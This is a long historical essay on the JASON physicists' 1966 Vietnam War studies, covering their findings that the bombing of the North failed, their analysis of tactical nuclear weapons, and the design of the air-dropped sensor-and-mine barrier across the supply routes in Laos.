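# The JASON scientists and the Vietnam electronic barrier: a case of influence from inside

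## Who were the JASON scientists, and what war were they asked to help with?

JASON began in 1959–60 as a group of American academic scientists, most of them physicists, who kept their university posts and advised the US defense establishment, mainly in the summer and usually on classified problems. In 1966 they worked on the Vietnam War with several senior scientists from Harvard and MIT. Together they told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that the bombing of North Vietnam was not working, and they designed a barrier of air-dropped mines, electronic sensors and air strikes to cut the North's supply routes instead. McNamara adopted the idea, but the armed services reshaped it and went on bombing. When the scientists' part in the barrier became public, some of their colleagues denounced them as war criminals. The episode bears on whether experts who dislike a policy can change it by working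 for the people who run it.

The written record of JASON's early years is thin because most of its reports were secret and its administrators later threw out their files. Most of what remains is recollection, some from decades later and some from interviews that opponents of the war conducted in 1972.

### How JASON began

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans feared their country was losing its technical lead. Four months later the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to pay for advanced military research. Senior physicists, many of whom had built the atomic bomb or radar during the Second World War, wanted to bring a younger generation into defense work. In 1958 one of them, John Wheeler of Princeton, led a summer study of military problems called Project 137. According to *Keith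 Brueckner (1924–2014). A biographical memoir* (Bialek, 2023), the participants included Keith Brueckner, Marvin Goldberger and Kenneth Watson, who later took the lead in forming JASON.

By then, Wheeler and his Princeton colleagues had proposed a permanent defense laboratory, while the younger physicists were thinking of setting up a private consulting company. In *Interview of David Katcher* (1986), the historian Finn Aaserud suggested to Katcher, JASON's first executive secretary, that the laboratory plan failed because nobody wanted to head it. Katcher agreed that this made sense. He thought physicists in their most productive years would give up a summer, but would not have left their research for a full-time post.

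The plan for a consulting company got further. Charles Townes, a Columbia physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser, heard about it while he was vice president of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit research center that worked under contract to the Pentagon. Townes approached Herbert York, a senior Pentagon research official who knew many of the physicists personally. York immediately approved $250,000, according to Palladium's *When Elite Physicists Advised Washington* (2022). The physicists dropped the company and let IDA act as their business manager. Goldberger's wife, Mildred, named the group after Jason, the hero of the Greek myth, so JASON is not an acronym.

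### Members, money and clearances

Townes, Brueckner, Goldberger, Watson and Murray Gell-Mann formed the first steering committee, with Goldberger as chairman until 1966. Other early members included Freeman Dyson, Leon Lederman, Donald Glaser and the oceanographer Walter Munk, and the founders also sought out promising younger people such as Steven Weinberg and Henry Kendall. Bialek lists eighteen people, including the steering committee and the younger recruits, and eight of them won a Nobel Prize before or after joining. Senior advisers, including Wheeler, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, could come to meetings when they liked. JASON had about 20 members in the early 1960s and about 40 by the end of the decade.

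Members chose new members. There was no application, fixed term or formal vote. Someone proposed a colleague, the steering committee discussed the proposal, and an objection from a member was probably enough to block the candidate. Personal connections mattered a lot. *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler* (Aaserud, 1987) records that Blankenbecler's membership grew out of his university work with Goldberger. Katcher and others at IDA had to fend off bureaucratic demands for rotation and limited terms. Katcher also took calls from established scientists who wanted to know why nobody had asked them to join.

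The arrangement protected the group's independence, since no official could pack it with friendly experts. It also let a few dozen people who had trained in the same field, and often in the same departments, decide who was fit to advise the Pentagon. Katcher considered the shared training a strength, because physicists could talk to each other in shorthand. He doubted that people from other sciences had worked as well with them.

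ARPA funded all of JASON's activities with a yearly sum instead of paying for each study separately. IDA provided administrative and technical support and paid the members as consultants. Glaser told a group of antiwar scientists at Berkeley that IDA could pay higher fees than the government was allowed to pay directly, and that JASON's security clearances went well beyond Top Secret. *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a pamphlet hostile to JASON, reports both remarks. Its summaries of the interviews with Glaser and Goldberger are fairly reliable, because both men commented on drafts and the pamphlet incorporates a number of their comments. Townes and Watson rejected the summaries of their own interviews as misrepresentations.

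### A working year

During the academic year JASON met for a couple of long weekends, at which officials described problems that troubled the Defense Department. The members then decided what to work on, without written task orders. Bialek says the founders planned it this way, so that agencies would lay out a range of concerns and the scientists would form their own questions from them. Seymour Deitchman, an IDA staff member who worked with JASON in 1966, knew of no topic that the Pentagon had turned down, though the group did have to clear its choices so that officials would arrange the briefings. Deitchman wrote down these recollections in 2003, in *An Insider's Account*, and warned that memories fade and run together.

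JASON members could refuse a problem, but they depended on government insiders to learn that it existed. Most officials did not know what a theoretical physicist could do for them, so most topics probably came, by Katcher's estimate, from a few senior scientists who also advised the White House and knew which technical questions were causing trouble there.

JASON did its main work in a summer study of about six weeks on or near a university campus. In 1966 the group took over an empty dormitory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Visitors from the Defense Department gave briefings or proposed ideas, and the members split into small groups, most often pairs. In the early years, despite the secrecy, all members received reports on each other's work and could join another group's problem if it interested them. On the last day of the 1966 session, each team briefed the whole study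 group.

The JASON scientists were proud of their informality. Katcher remembered that during a visit to a Navy laboratory, Munk, who headed the team, cut off a presentation of the Navy's organization chart because the visitors did not need it. The hosts had planned the day tightly and had to scramble to move the rest of the schedule up.

Until the mid-1960s, most of the problems concerned the physics behind a weapon or a detector, such as the effects of nuclear explosions, missile defense, and infrared sensing. Katcher insisted that members' politics affected what they chose to work on but never the work itself, but Glaser told Brown and colleagues that political considerations were neither small nor incidental. The two men may have had different years in mind. Katcher left IDA in 1966, partly out of discomfort with the war, while Glaser took part in that summer's study of the bombing, where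 technical and political judgment were much harder to separate than in a calculation about infrared light.

Goldberger dated JASON's real involvement in war-related work to 1966, but the group had taken some interest in the subject earlier. He recalled an informal study group on the war in the summer of 1964, and IDA's annual report for 1965 listed counterinsurgency, including the problem of detecting people, among JASON's interests.

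### The Cambridge group

The 1966 study came about because four older men in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approached McNamara. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist, had been President Eisenhower's science adviser. Jerome Wiesner of MIT had held the same job under President Kennedy. Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist, had been Kennedy's deputy national security adviser, and Jerrold Zacharias was an MIT physicist with long experience of military research. Goldberger called them the "Charles River Gang," after the river that runs past both universities.

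The four Cambridge scientists are easy to confuse with JASON because the two groups worked together in 1966 and the resulting study took JASON's name, a label Goldberger objected to. JASON had a contract, clearances and several dozen people who were used to working together, while the Cambridge group could get a hearing from the secretary of defense. Some people had ties to both circles. Goldberger, for example, joined the President's Science Advisory Committee, the panel of scientists that reported to the White House, in 1965.

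Deitchman believed that Kistiakowsky's past service as a presidential adviser gave him access to McNamara. The Defense Department's own historians explained more fully why McNamara would listen to the scientists in the study. Their account appears in the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the war that the department completed in 1968 and newspapers revealed in 1971. The scientists had helped the government produce many of its most advanced weapons since the Second World War, and the public did not associate them with the professors who were openly criticizing the war. McNamara could therefore treat their doubts as coming from friends, a standing that would have been hard to keep if they had criticized the war in public.

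### The war in 1966

An international agreement in 1954 had divided Vietnam near the 17th parallel, with a communist government in Hanoi to the north and a US-backed government in Saigon to the south. The demilitarized zone (DMZ), a narrow strip that was supposed to be free of troops, ran along the line. In South Vietnam, communist-led insurgents whom Americans called the Viet Cong were fighting the Saigon government, and Hanoi was sending them supplies and, increasingly, soldiers.

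In 1959 Hanoi had opened supply routes by sea along the coast and overland through southern Laos. The overland routes became the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths. Trucks and porters carried the supplies, while soldiers mostly walked. Much of the traffic left North Vietnam through a few mountain passes, turned south inside Laos and entered South Vietnam from the west. Because this traffic went around the DMZ, sealing the DMZ would not have closed the trail. Military planners called this movement infiltration, and they called the effort to stop it along the way interdiction.

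Bombing the passes was harder than it sounded. Deitchman recalled that at Mu Gia, one of the most important passes, the road ran along a ledge cut into a steep hillside. American aircraft bombed the area constantly but had trouble hitting the road itself, and repair crews quickly fixed any damage.

The larger bombing campaign, Rolling Thunder, struck North Vietnam directly from March 1965 to October 1968, according to Clodfelter's *Air Power and Limited War*. The Pentagon Papers' *The Rolling Thunder Program Begins* recounts how President Lyndon Johnson's administration turned the reprisal raids of February 1965 by stages into a sustained campaign of rising intensity. Its planners had two main aims: to reduce North Vietnam's ability to support the insurgencies in South Vietnam and Laos, and to raise the pressure until Hanoi decided that the war was no longer worth fighting. The section headings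 of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing as Policy Tool Vietnam* list other purposes, including punishing the North, helping negotiations and boosting morale. Having so many purposes made the campaign hard to call a failure, because its defenders could always point to another one. The 1966 study concentrated on the two main aims and found little sign that the bombing was achieving either.

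The ground war had settled into a stalemate. Large US combat forces arrived in the spring of 1965 but brought no immediate turnabout, and by that summer the communist forces had recovered from any surprise, according to the Pentagon history excerpted on Famous Trials' *The Complete Pentagon Papers Online*. American strategy relied on attrition, killing enemy soldiers faster than Hanoi could replace them. While working with JASON, Deitchman saw that this strategy was flawed because the communist forces started most of the fights and could therefore limit their losses to what recruitment would replace.

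Johnson and McNamara set policy for the war in Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised them under their chairman, General Earle Wheeler. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, the commander in chief in the Pacific (CINCPAC), ran the air war against the North from Hawaii, and General William Westmoreland commanded US forces in South Vietnam. A civilian's proposal had to pass through several levels of command. When McNamara wanted a military opinion on an early plan for a barrier in March 1966, the chiefs cabled Sharp, Sharp asked his subordinates, and the answer took two weeks. The officers in that chain would have to carry out whatever the scientists proposed, and many of them wanted heavier bombing of the North.

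### What counts as influence from inside

Insider influence means a change in what a government considers, decides, carries out or brings about that would not have happened without the advisers. It is hard to establish because it requires working out what would have happened anyway. An adviser who recommends a course that the minister has already settled on has access, but no influence on that decision.

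First, advisers can change the agenda. Suppose a county health board has never discussed radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. Then a geologist on its advisory panel brings in measurements from school basements. The board may end up doing nothing, but it is now considering the issue.

Influencing a decision takes more than giving advice before it is made. For example, a city council might be about to approve a waste incinerator, then vote for a recycling plant after hearing from its engineers. If most of the councillors had already privately turned against the incinerator, the engineers gave them a reason to cite but had little effect on the vote.

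The people who carry out a decision are seldom the people who made it, so advisers can influence a decision without controlling its execution. For example, a transport department might accept its advisers' design for a cycle lane behind a concrete curb, but the road crew, short of money, might paint a white line instead. The advisers would have persuaded the department, but cyclists would not have the lane they designed.

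Following advice faithfully can still leave the outcome unchanged. A town might install speed cameras exactly where its safety experts recommended, but if drivers switch to the side streets, as many people may get hurt as before. Letters and minutes can help show who raised a subject or swung a vote, but they are much less useful for judging outcomes, which depend on how other people respond. In a war, those people include an enemy trying to defeat the plan.

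## Why was the 1966 study held, and what did it say about bombing and nuclear weapons?

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, sent the Pentagon the idea of a barrier in January 1966, months before the scientists took it up. He regularly wrote memos to John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense for international security affairs. Fisher thought the bombing had failed to break Hanoi's will, and he wanted to give the administration another way to stop infiltration so that it could end the bombing of the North. He proposed a line of barbed wire, mines and chemicals across the DMZ and the Laotian panhandle, the narrow southern part of Laos. Aircraft would lay most of it, because the terrain was difficult to build on and a construction force would probably meet fierce military opposition.

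Six weeks later McNaughton sent McNamara a lightly edited version. Fisher had seen some evidence that the bombing stiffened Hanoi's resolve, but McNaughton wrote that there was no evidence of an effect either way. He added that the bombing might or might not have reduced the flow of men and supplies, and that future bombing could not be expected to reduce that flow below what the Viet Cong needed. So one of McNamara's senior officials had put the main case against the bombing in writing about half a year before the scientists did.

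McNaughton's memo described a heavier barrier than Fisher had in mind, with minefields, walls, ditches and military strong points, flanked by strips of defoliated land. If necessary, it would run about 160 miles, from the sea to the Mekong River. In Laos, the United States would seek a ten-mile-wide zone, perhaps by leasing the land. Bombing would continue only for interdiction or to protect the construction, and Washington might announce that all bombing of the North would end once infiltration stopped and nobody opposed the construction.

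Admiral Sharp replied to the Joint Chiefs on April 7 that the barrier would need seven or eight US divisions and might take up to four years to become fully operational. He advised against it, adding that it would tie troops to a static defense and strain the supply system. The Pentagon historians thought he had exaggerated the problems. Even so, his objections applied to a wall that soldiers had to build and guard, and much less to a line dropped from aircraft. In March, the Army had started a program to develop devices for blocking trails and have them ready for testing within six to nine months.

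### McNamara's request

At about the same time, the four Cambridge scientists offered to form a summer working group on technical aspects of the war. They made the offer through Adam Yarmolinsky, who worked for McNaughton. The earliest documents indicate that the scientists took the first step, although the Pentagon historians thought the idea might have started inside the Pentagon.

McNamara liked the idea. On April 16 he wrote to Zacharias and asked the group to study "technical possibilities in relation to our military operations in Vietnam." Ten days later he gave McNaughton, who was to oversee the project, a list of topics for the scientists. The first was a "fence" across the infiltration trails. The others included warning systems, night reconnaissance, defoliation and weapons for denying an area to the enemy. The list did not include nuclear weapons or an assessment of the bombing.

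The Pentagon gave the contract to IDA, which ran the study through JASON. The group grew to 67 people, 20 of them IDA staff. Starting on June 13, it met in Wellesley, Massachusetts, for ten days of briefings by senior officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. The participants then split into four groups and worked through July and August.

Deitchman remembered some details differently from the Pentagon historians. He placed the Massachusetts meeting at a girls' school in late April or early May, and he recalled three lines of work: the bombing, the barrier and nuclear weapons. The historians are more reliable on the dates because they had the documents and were writing within about two years of the events. But Deitchman also recalled an afternoon at the school, which they left out, when he and five JASON members worked out the basic scheme for the barrier.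 If he is right, the scientists had outlined their alternative before most of the summer's analysis began.

Dyson later denied that the barrier was JASON's work. In a 1998 recording, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he attributed it to a separate and more senior group in Massachusetts, which called itself JASON East and only borrowed JASON's administration. This is consistent with the Cambridge group's part in starting the study but hard to reconcile with Deitchman's account. Deitchman named Henry Kendall, George Zweig and Fredrik Zachariasen, all JASON members, among the people in the room, and he remembered spending most of the summer session in Santa Barbara on the barrier. He helped write the barrier report, while Dyson was working on something else.

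### What the scientists hoped to do

According to Deitchman, the JASON scientists were troubled by a bombing campaign that seemed endless and wanted to help the country find a way out of the stalemate. A barrier in Laos might ease the pressure to bomb supply sources in the North.

Not everyone in JASON shared that purpose. Weinberg, in *What is JASON?*, recalled that some members saw the war as a military problem their expertise might help with, and others saw it as a nasty business best ended by winning it. He belonged to a third group, which wanted nothing to do with the war. Dyson's reasons for staying involved dated from the Second World War, when he was a civilian scientist with the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command. He had concluded that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it.

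These recollections all date from three decades or more after the event, when few people would have wanted to be remembered as enthusiasts for the war. The 1966 documents support part of what Deitchman said, because the scientists recommended the barrier as an alternative to bombing the North. The documents are weaker evidence of individual motives, since a barrier that worked would have appealed as much to someone who wanted to end the bombing as to someone who wanted to win.

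### The bombing study

While the scientists were working, the Air Force and Navy began a campaign against North Vietnam's petroleum stores on June 29 that amounted to a test of the bombing under study. McNamara told Sharp on July 8 that President Johnson wanted the fuel system strangled and that Sharp should not feel limited in the number of flights. By the end of July, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated, the raids had destroyed 70 percent of the large storage sites on the chiefs' target list. The North still had enough fuel. Tankers anchored off Haiphong and unloaded into barges, usually at night, and more fuel arrived in drums that were easy to scatter and hide.

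The scientists submitted four reports at the end of August: one on the bombing, one on the enemy's logistics and manpower, one on the barrier, and a summary. Outside McNamara's office, only General Wheeler and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, received copies.

The scientists wrote that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. Supporters of heavier bombing blamed Washington's limits on targets. The scientists agreed that these limits had made the campaign less effective, but thought they did not fully explain the result. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry of military value. Soviet and Chinese supplies passed through it on their way south, and the forces in the South needed so little from outside that the traffic used only a small fraction of the transport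 network. North Vietnam also had plenty of spare labor for repairs.

Foreign aid also offset the cost of the bombing to Hanoi. Intelligence analysts put the measurable damage at about $86 million by mid-July 1966, while the Soviet Union and China had given North Vietnam an estimated $250 million to $400 million in aid in 1965 alone. Much of what the bombs destroyed was of little use to the war effort. The North Vietnamese abandoned their barracks, left storage sites in ruins and did little to repair damaged power stations, but they worked hard to keep roads and railways open.

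The petroleum raids gave the scientists a clear example, because even a much more successful campaign against fuel could have left infiltration largely unaffected. Trucks in Laos accounted for less than 5 percent of the North's petroleum needs, and the communist forces in South Vietnam needed no petroleum from the North.

The military's plans for heavier bombing included mining Haiphong, attacking a wider area and flying more armed reconnaissance. The scientists expected these measures to make moving supplies harder and more expensive, but not to seriously damage Hanoi's ability to keep them moving, because the required volume was so low, the countermeasures had worked and the Soviet Union and China seemed willing to pay. The North could also keep sending men at the same rate or a higher one. In theory, bombing would limit the war in the South at some point, but the scientists saw no way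 to identify that point and no sign that Hanoi was close to it.

The scientists had less evidence about Hanoi's will to fight. They found no tangible sign that the bombing had weakened it, and they thought the course of the war in the South and the support of Hanoi's allies probably mattered more. The raids stirred patriotic feeling among ordinary people, but evacuations split up families and lowered morale. The scientists thought the planners of Rolling Thunder had ignored a well-documented historical pattern, in which societies under direct attack tend to support their governments more strongly and learn to repair damage quickly.

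The scientists' most far-reaching criticism was of how Washington judged the bombing campaign. Officials assumed that destruction in the North would put pressure on its leaders, and that this pressure, together with losses in the South, would persuade them that they were losing more from the war than they could gain. Intelligence agencies counted the destroyed bridges and fuel tanks but did not systematically study either assumption. The scientists concluded that nobody had a sound basis for predicting how much force would achieve Washington's objectives, or whether any feasible amount would.

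The scientists collected no new data in Vietnam and worked largely from the government's own intelligence. Some of the agencies were coming to similar conclusions. At the end of July the CIA estimated that the North could still import enough fuel to keep at least its essential military and economic traffic moving. The finding of "no measurable effect" did not rule out some effect, because infiltration had risen during the bombing but might have risen faster without it, and no one could observe what would have happened. The scientists' forecast about heavier raids was uncertain, but reasonable given how little the southern forces needed.

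McNaughton was one of the first officials to hear the results, and Deitchman remembered that he was unhappy. The scientists told him that the figures on enemy casualties and infiltration were too uncertain to show whether the United States had a winning strategy. As Deitchman understood him, McNaughton faulted the study for not proving him right rather than rethinking the strategy. His reaction is odd, because he had told McNamara much the same thing about the bombing that spring. He may have been more upset about the strategy of attrition, which the study also examined, or Deitchman may have misread him; there is no second account of the meeting. JASON scientists studied the bombing again in December 1967.

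### The nuclear weapons study

Four JASON members, Dyson, Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, spent part of the same summer studying what would happen if the United States used tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam. The question was not on McNamara's list, and the four later disagreed about what had prompted them to study it.

Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, traced the study to a party, probably in the spring of 1966, where a high-ranking officer with access to President Johnson suggested that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time." In the 1998 recording, Dyson identified the officer as Maxwell Taylor, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs who was then advising Johnson, and said that all four authors heard him. Weinberg remembered only a rumor that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing for nuclear weapons. Gomer, in *What is JASON?*, thought he had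 been the study's main instigator and did not mention an overheard remark.

Dyson could not tell whether the officer was joking. If the officer was Taylor, he may well have been, since *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War* (Tannenwald, 2003) describes him as more doubtful than other commanders about the need for nuclear weapons in a wider war. But Deitchman often heard military planners suggest that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass for good and push the supply traffic toward the coast, where it would be easier to attack.

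Deitchman thought, but was not sure, that McNamara or McNaughton might have raised the subject with the scientists. He agreed when Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute, a research organization that studies security in Asia, suggested that the scientists' own initiative had met a need in McNamara's office. Tannenwald found no Pentagon request for the study. She suggests that McNamara and McNaughton may have approved it because it would show what a bad idea nuclear weapons were.

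The authors deliberately left their moral objections out of *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967). Gomer believed that using the weapons would be "immoral folly" but that moral arguments would "cut little ice" with the people in power. Weinberg feared that raising ethical questions would make the analysis look biased, and he assumed that readers would consider themselves as capable of moral judgment as he was. In the report, they explained their narrow focus as a wish to stay within technical military analysis, and they considered only strikes on military targets in the combat area that avoided civilian casualties as far as practicable.

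The first difficulty with using nuclear weapons was finding targets. In the Army's war games, each nuclear strike on troops caused about 100 casualties, but those troops were fighting large battles with tanks and artillery. The Viet Cong and North Vietnamese moved in small groups under the trees. In one Army exercise, a reconnaissance plane flew eight sorties over military targets and spotted none of them. Games at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had produced much higher enemy losses. In one, 208 nuclear weapons killed 140,000 soldiers in 30 days, but only because the players had marched a force of 310,000 men into the region within days. Dyson and colleagues judged the RAND estimates about ten times too high.

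The mountain passes looked like more promising targets. A few hundred large weapons could knock down enough forest to block every pass and trail between North Vietnam and Laos, but the authors pointed out that "a tree can only be blown down once." They assumed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day, and admitted that this was intuition, since one foot seemed too little and 100 feet too much. At that rate, 50,000 men would clear about 95 miles a day. A substantial fraction of the trails would be open again in a month or two, and the fallen trunks would shelter the traffic from further strikes.

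Radioactive fallout might have kept the routes closed for longer. To test this, the authors calculated the radiation dose that a person would receive while walking across a contaminated strip of land:

dose = 60,000 × Y ÷ (L × V × T^1.2)

The dose is in rem, a unit of radiation exposure. Y is the amount of fission products, measured in megatons of explosive yield, L is the length of the front in miles, V is the walker's speed in miles per hour, and T is the number of days since the explosions. The depth of the strip doesn't affect the dose, because a deeper strip spreads the same fallout more thinly but takes proportionally longer to cross.

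A person could receive 40 rem twice without noticeable effects, so a useful fallout barrier had to deliver at least that dose. Delivering it to someone walking across two-week-old fallout at three miles an hour would take one megaton for every 20 miles of front, renewed every two weeks. A 100-mile barrier would use 130 megatons a year. Divided among 1,000 bombs, that is 130 kilotons each, nearly nine times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Wind would also carry the fallout to civilians on either side of the barrier, where the dose could be lethal. People living 200 miles away would receive roughly 400 rem over a year if the wind blew toward them half the time.

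The remaining option was to repeat Rolling Thunder with nuclear weapons. The authors thought this could be very effective against vehicles, bridges and railways. Using a RAND estimate that one nuclear weapon was equivalent to about 12 ordinary sorties, they calculated that the campaign would require around 3,000 weapons a year. But the enemy could still carry supplies on foot and by bicycle.

American forces, by contrast, were excellent targets because they were concentrated in 14 main bases with about 70 separate target areas. If the Soviet Union supplied about 100 small nuclear weapons, guerrillas firing them from the edges of the bases in a coordinated attack could effectively destroy America's ability to fight in Vietnam. China had far fewer weapons to give, but a handful could do enormous damage. One explosion at each of three bases might kill 5,000 Americans, as many casualties as the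 United States was then suffering in a year.

This half of the report now looks weaker than the other. The Nautilus Institute's *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in 1966* points out that the Soviet Union probably had no portable nuclear weapons at the time. Its large nuclear-capable mortar weighed three tons. Tannenwald adds that Moscow guarded its weapons so closely that it was unlikely to give any to North Vietnamese forces. The report acknowledged that little was known about small Soviet weapons but treated them as well within Soviet ability. Its case against American use of nuclear weapons does not depend on this threat, since they would have had little decisive effect even without retaliation.

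Dyson and colleagues also warned that guerrilla groups outside Vietnam might try to get nuclear weapons if they saw them used successfully against American troops, and that a few bombs could close the Panama Canal. Even if the war did not escalate, they argued, American use of nuclear weapons would weaken the barrier against nuclear war everywhere. They called the political effects "uniformly bad" and possibly "catastrophic." They thus made some political judgments despite the report's stated limits, but presented them as a matter of American interests.

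Weinberg later conceded that the conclusions were pretty much what the authors had expected, and that he would not have helped write the report if he had expected others. But he insisted that the analysis was honest. The text gives him some support, since the authors conceded that airfields were ideal nuclear targets, set out their calculations, and marked their weakest numbers as guesses. Still, a reader in the Pentagon would not have known that at least one author had agreed to take part only because he expected the answer to be no.

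### Did senior officials read it?

The authors sent the report to the Defense Department and heard nothing more. Dyson remembered no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether the report had any effect.

Deitchman believed that McNamara knew the results. He attended the scientists' briefing of McNamara around the beginning of September 1966, and he remembered that McNamara cut them off, said he had already read the report and turned to pages he had marked. They talked mainly about the barrier. Deitchman could not remember anyone mentioning nuclear weapons, but he assumed that the material McNamara had read covered them.

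The documents make that assumption doubtful. The Pentagon historians list the four reports that the scientists submitted at the end of August, and the nuclear study is not among them. Its cover is dated March 1967, so McNamara could not have read the published report before that meeting, though he may have seen a draft or heard a summary.

Other witnesses leave it unclear whether McNamara was briefed on the nuclear study. Harold Lewis, who led JASON at the time, told Hayes that the study had been no big deal and that the meeting with McNamara was a lunch to discuss the barrier. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research chief until about then, did not remember a briefing on the nuclear study and was sure he would have. Deitchman thought that Brown's successor, John Foster, had attended instead. McNamara told an interviewer years later that he remembered neither the study nor a briefing, though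 he accepted that there could have been one. The Congressional Record (2003) states flatly that the scientists' conclusions went to McNamara, but the memories of the people involved do not support that certainty.

Even if McNamara read the report, it probably did not change his mind. Tannenwald thinks he already firmly opposed using nuclear weapons, and in November 1964 he had told colleagues that he could not imagine a case in which they would be considered. Deitchman was more hopeful about the report's influence because he heard no more talk of nuclear weapons after returning to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966. Hayes reminded him that such talk had resumed. In February 1968, while North Vietnamese troops were besieging the Marine base at Khe Sanh, General Wheeler asked Admiral Sharp to have some of his brightest young planners look at nuclear options.

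## How was the barrier designed to work?

The scientists' alternative to bombing the North was a system of small mines and microphones that aircraft would scatter across the supply routes in Laos. Patrol planes would monitor the microphones around the clock and call in air strikes on any movement they detected. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966) describes the system's components, estimates how much of each it would use up, and considers how the North Vietnamese might defeat it.

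The title page lists nine authors and six associates, including Gell-Mann, Lederman, Kendall and Goldberger, under the name of IDA's JASON division, so Dyson was wrong to deny that the barrier was JASON's work. He may have been thinking of a group that worked in parallel with JASON on a manned fence along the border. That group never finished a report, but its work made the fence look unattractive. The terrain was extreme, enemy troops skilled at ambush were everywhere, and more Americans would die doing the work. Admiral Sharp had raised similar objections in April.

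The JASON scientists did not present the air-laid barrier as a new idea, but they proposed it on a much larger scale. Conventional minefields were 100 to 200 meters deep. Theirs would be kilometers deep, with sensors listening continuously and aircraft constantly bombing and laying fresh mines. Some of the scientists would have been good at inventing new devices, but they decided against it because development might take two or three years, and by then the war might have changed too much for a barrier to matter. They spent most of their time on what they called the more prosaic task of fitting together equipment that would be available within about a year.

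The JASON scientists expected a long war. They thought that if the barrier cut the flow of men and supplies to the large regular units in South Vietnam's Central Highlands, the fighting there might gradually shrink and the risk of escalation might fall. The barrier could also give South Vietnam time to build a border defense it could maintain after the Americans left.

### What the scientists knew about the trail

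The JASON scientists heard from the service chiefs, the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the US ambassador to Laos and several officers back from the field. Frederick Brandtner, a geologist who also briefed them, had spent months reconstructing the foot trails from prisoner interrogations and aerial photographs. Deitchman later credited JASON with being the first to work out the nature of the trail system. That claim seems generous given Brandtner's work, although the scientists seem to have assembled an unusually full picture from scattered sources.

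Battalions walked the trail in companies or platoons spaced about a day apart, and each soldier carried 60 to 70 pounds. They camped near rest stations four to six hours' walk apart, where a small staff kept food. Although there were many trails, most troops appeared to use only two, one through the center of the DMZ and one that skirted its northwest corner and continued through Laos.

About 600 supply trucks were operating in Laos at any time. They drove at night, at five to ten miles an hour, usually in convoys of about ten. When the drivers heard aircraft, they switched off their lights and pulled into turnouts under the trees. In places, the turnouts were only half a kilometer apart. Porters took over where the roads ended. One man could move about 100 pounds on his back or 500 pounds on a bicycle, and the JASON scientists believed that porters could replace the trucks altogether if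 Hanoi recruited enough of them.

American aircraft were already flying about 5,000 sorties a month over the Laotian panhandle, ten times as many as in 1965. They had stopped nearly all daytime traffic on one stretch of the road network but had little success at night. Two B-52 strikes on the Mu Gia pass had closed the road for only 18 to 48 hours. Repair crews sometimes left a bomb crater unfilled so that the road looked broken from the air, then covered it with a temporary bridge after dark. The JASON scientists concluded that enough trucks were getting through to support the war. They wanted sensors because these could work in the dark and did not require anyone to see the target.

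The briefings contradicted each other on basic points, such as whether trucks drove with their lights on, whether troops rode through Laos in trucks, and whether military supplies came through Cambodia. The JASON scientists suspected that many of the conflicting statements were true of different places or seasons, and they described their own account as a kind of consensus. As far as they could find out, US intelligence knew nothing about how the North Vietnamese controlled the network or kept its accounts, which surprised them in such an elaborate operation. A year later, intelligence analysts had at least part of the answer. The CIA's *Reactions to a Certain US Course of Action* (1967) placed the whole system under North Vietnam's Ministry of Defense and identified the 559th Transportation Group as the unit running the supply network.

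The traffic estimates were just as loose. The JASON scientists estimated that 4,500 to 7,000 soldiers a month and 30 to 300 tons of truck-borne supplies a day were moving along the trail. For most of their calculations they used 7,000 soldiers, the top of the range, but only 180 tons, which is close to the middle. The Nautilus Institute's *Targeting Ho Chi Minh Trail* describes a September 1966 intelligence study that put the traffic in late 1965 at 4,500 soldiers a month and 300 tons a day. By that estimate, the design assumed more soldiers and less truck traffic than there were.

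### Choosing the ground

The mountain passes between North Vietnam and Laos seemed a natural place for a barrier because there were few of them, almost nobody lived there, and all of Laos would lie on the American side. But the passes were close to North Vietnamese forces, which already defended Mu Gia strongly. The JASON scientists had also heard that trucks might soon be able to cross the mountains at eight places, and people on foot could cross at many more. They admitted they had not had time to study the passes properly.

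A line along the border between Laos and South Vietnam would have been easier for American forces to reach, but it was long and had many crossing points. The JASON scientists chose the area around Route 9, a road a little south of the DMZ that runs from the South Vietnamese coast to the Mekong. It was the shortest line available, and few people lived there.

The barrier would have two parts. The part against soldiers would cover about 100 by 20 kilometers, from the southern edge of the DMZ into the mountains of eastern Laos, where steep V-shaped valleys left less room for alternative trails. The part against trucks would lie in Laos, where the terrain confined the road network to a narrow strip. Its size was about 100 by 40 kilometers in the plan's summary and 120 by 30 in the detailed description. If necessary, a manned fence could close the gap between the eastern end and the sea. At the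 western end, the plan relied on the Laotian army to keep holding the plain along the Mekong.

### The minefield

The main weapon against people on foot was the Gravel mine, a small cloth-covered explosive that aircraft would release in enormous numbers. Manufacturers stored the mines in liquid Freon, which kept them safe to handle. Once a mine was in the open, the Freon evaporated and the explosive became sensitive to pressure.

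The JASON scientists planned to mine the unused, overgrown routes in about 20 valleys so that North Vietnamese soldiers could not switch to them. Traffic would then have to stay on the two main trails, where the sensors were densest. The scientists did not expect mines to close those two trails, because they assumed that the North Vietnamese would see the mines on the hard-packed earth and sweep them away.

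The valleys and slopes were equivalent to a strip 100 kilometers long and 5 kilometers wide, with mines on half of it. That makes 250 square kilometers. The plan called for 13 million mines a month:

13,000,000 ÷ 250 = 52,000 mines per square kilometer

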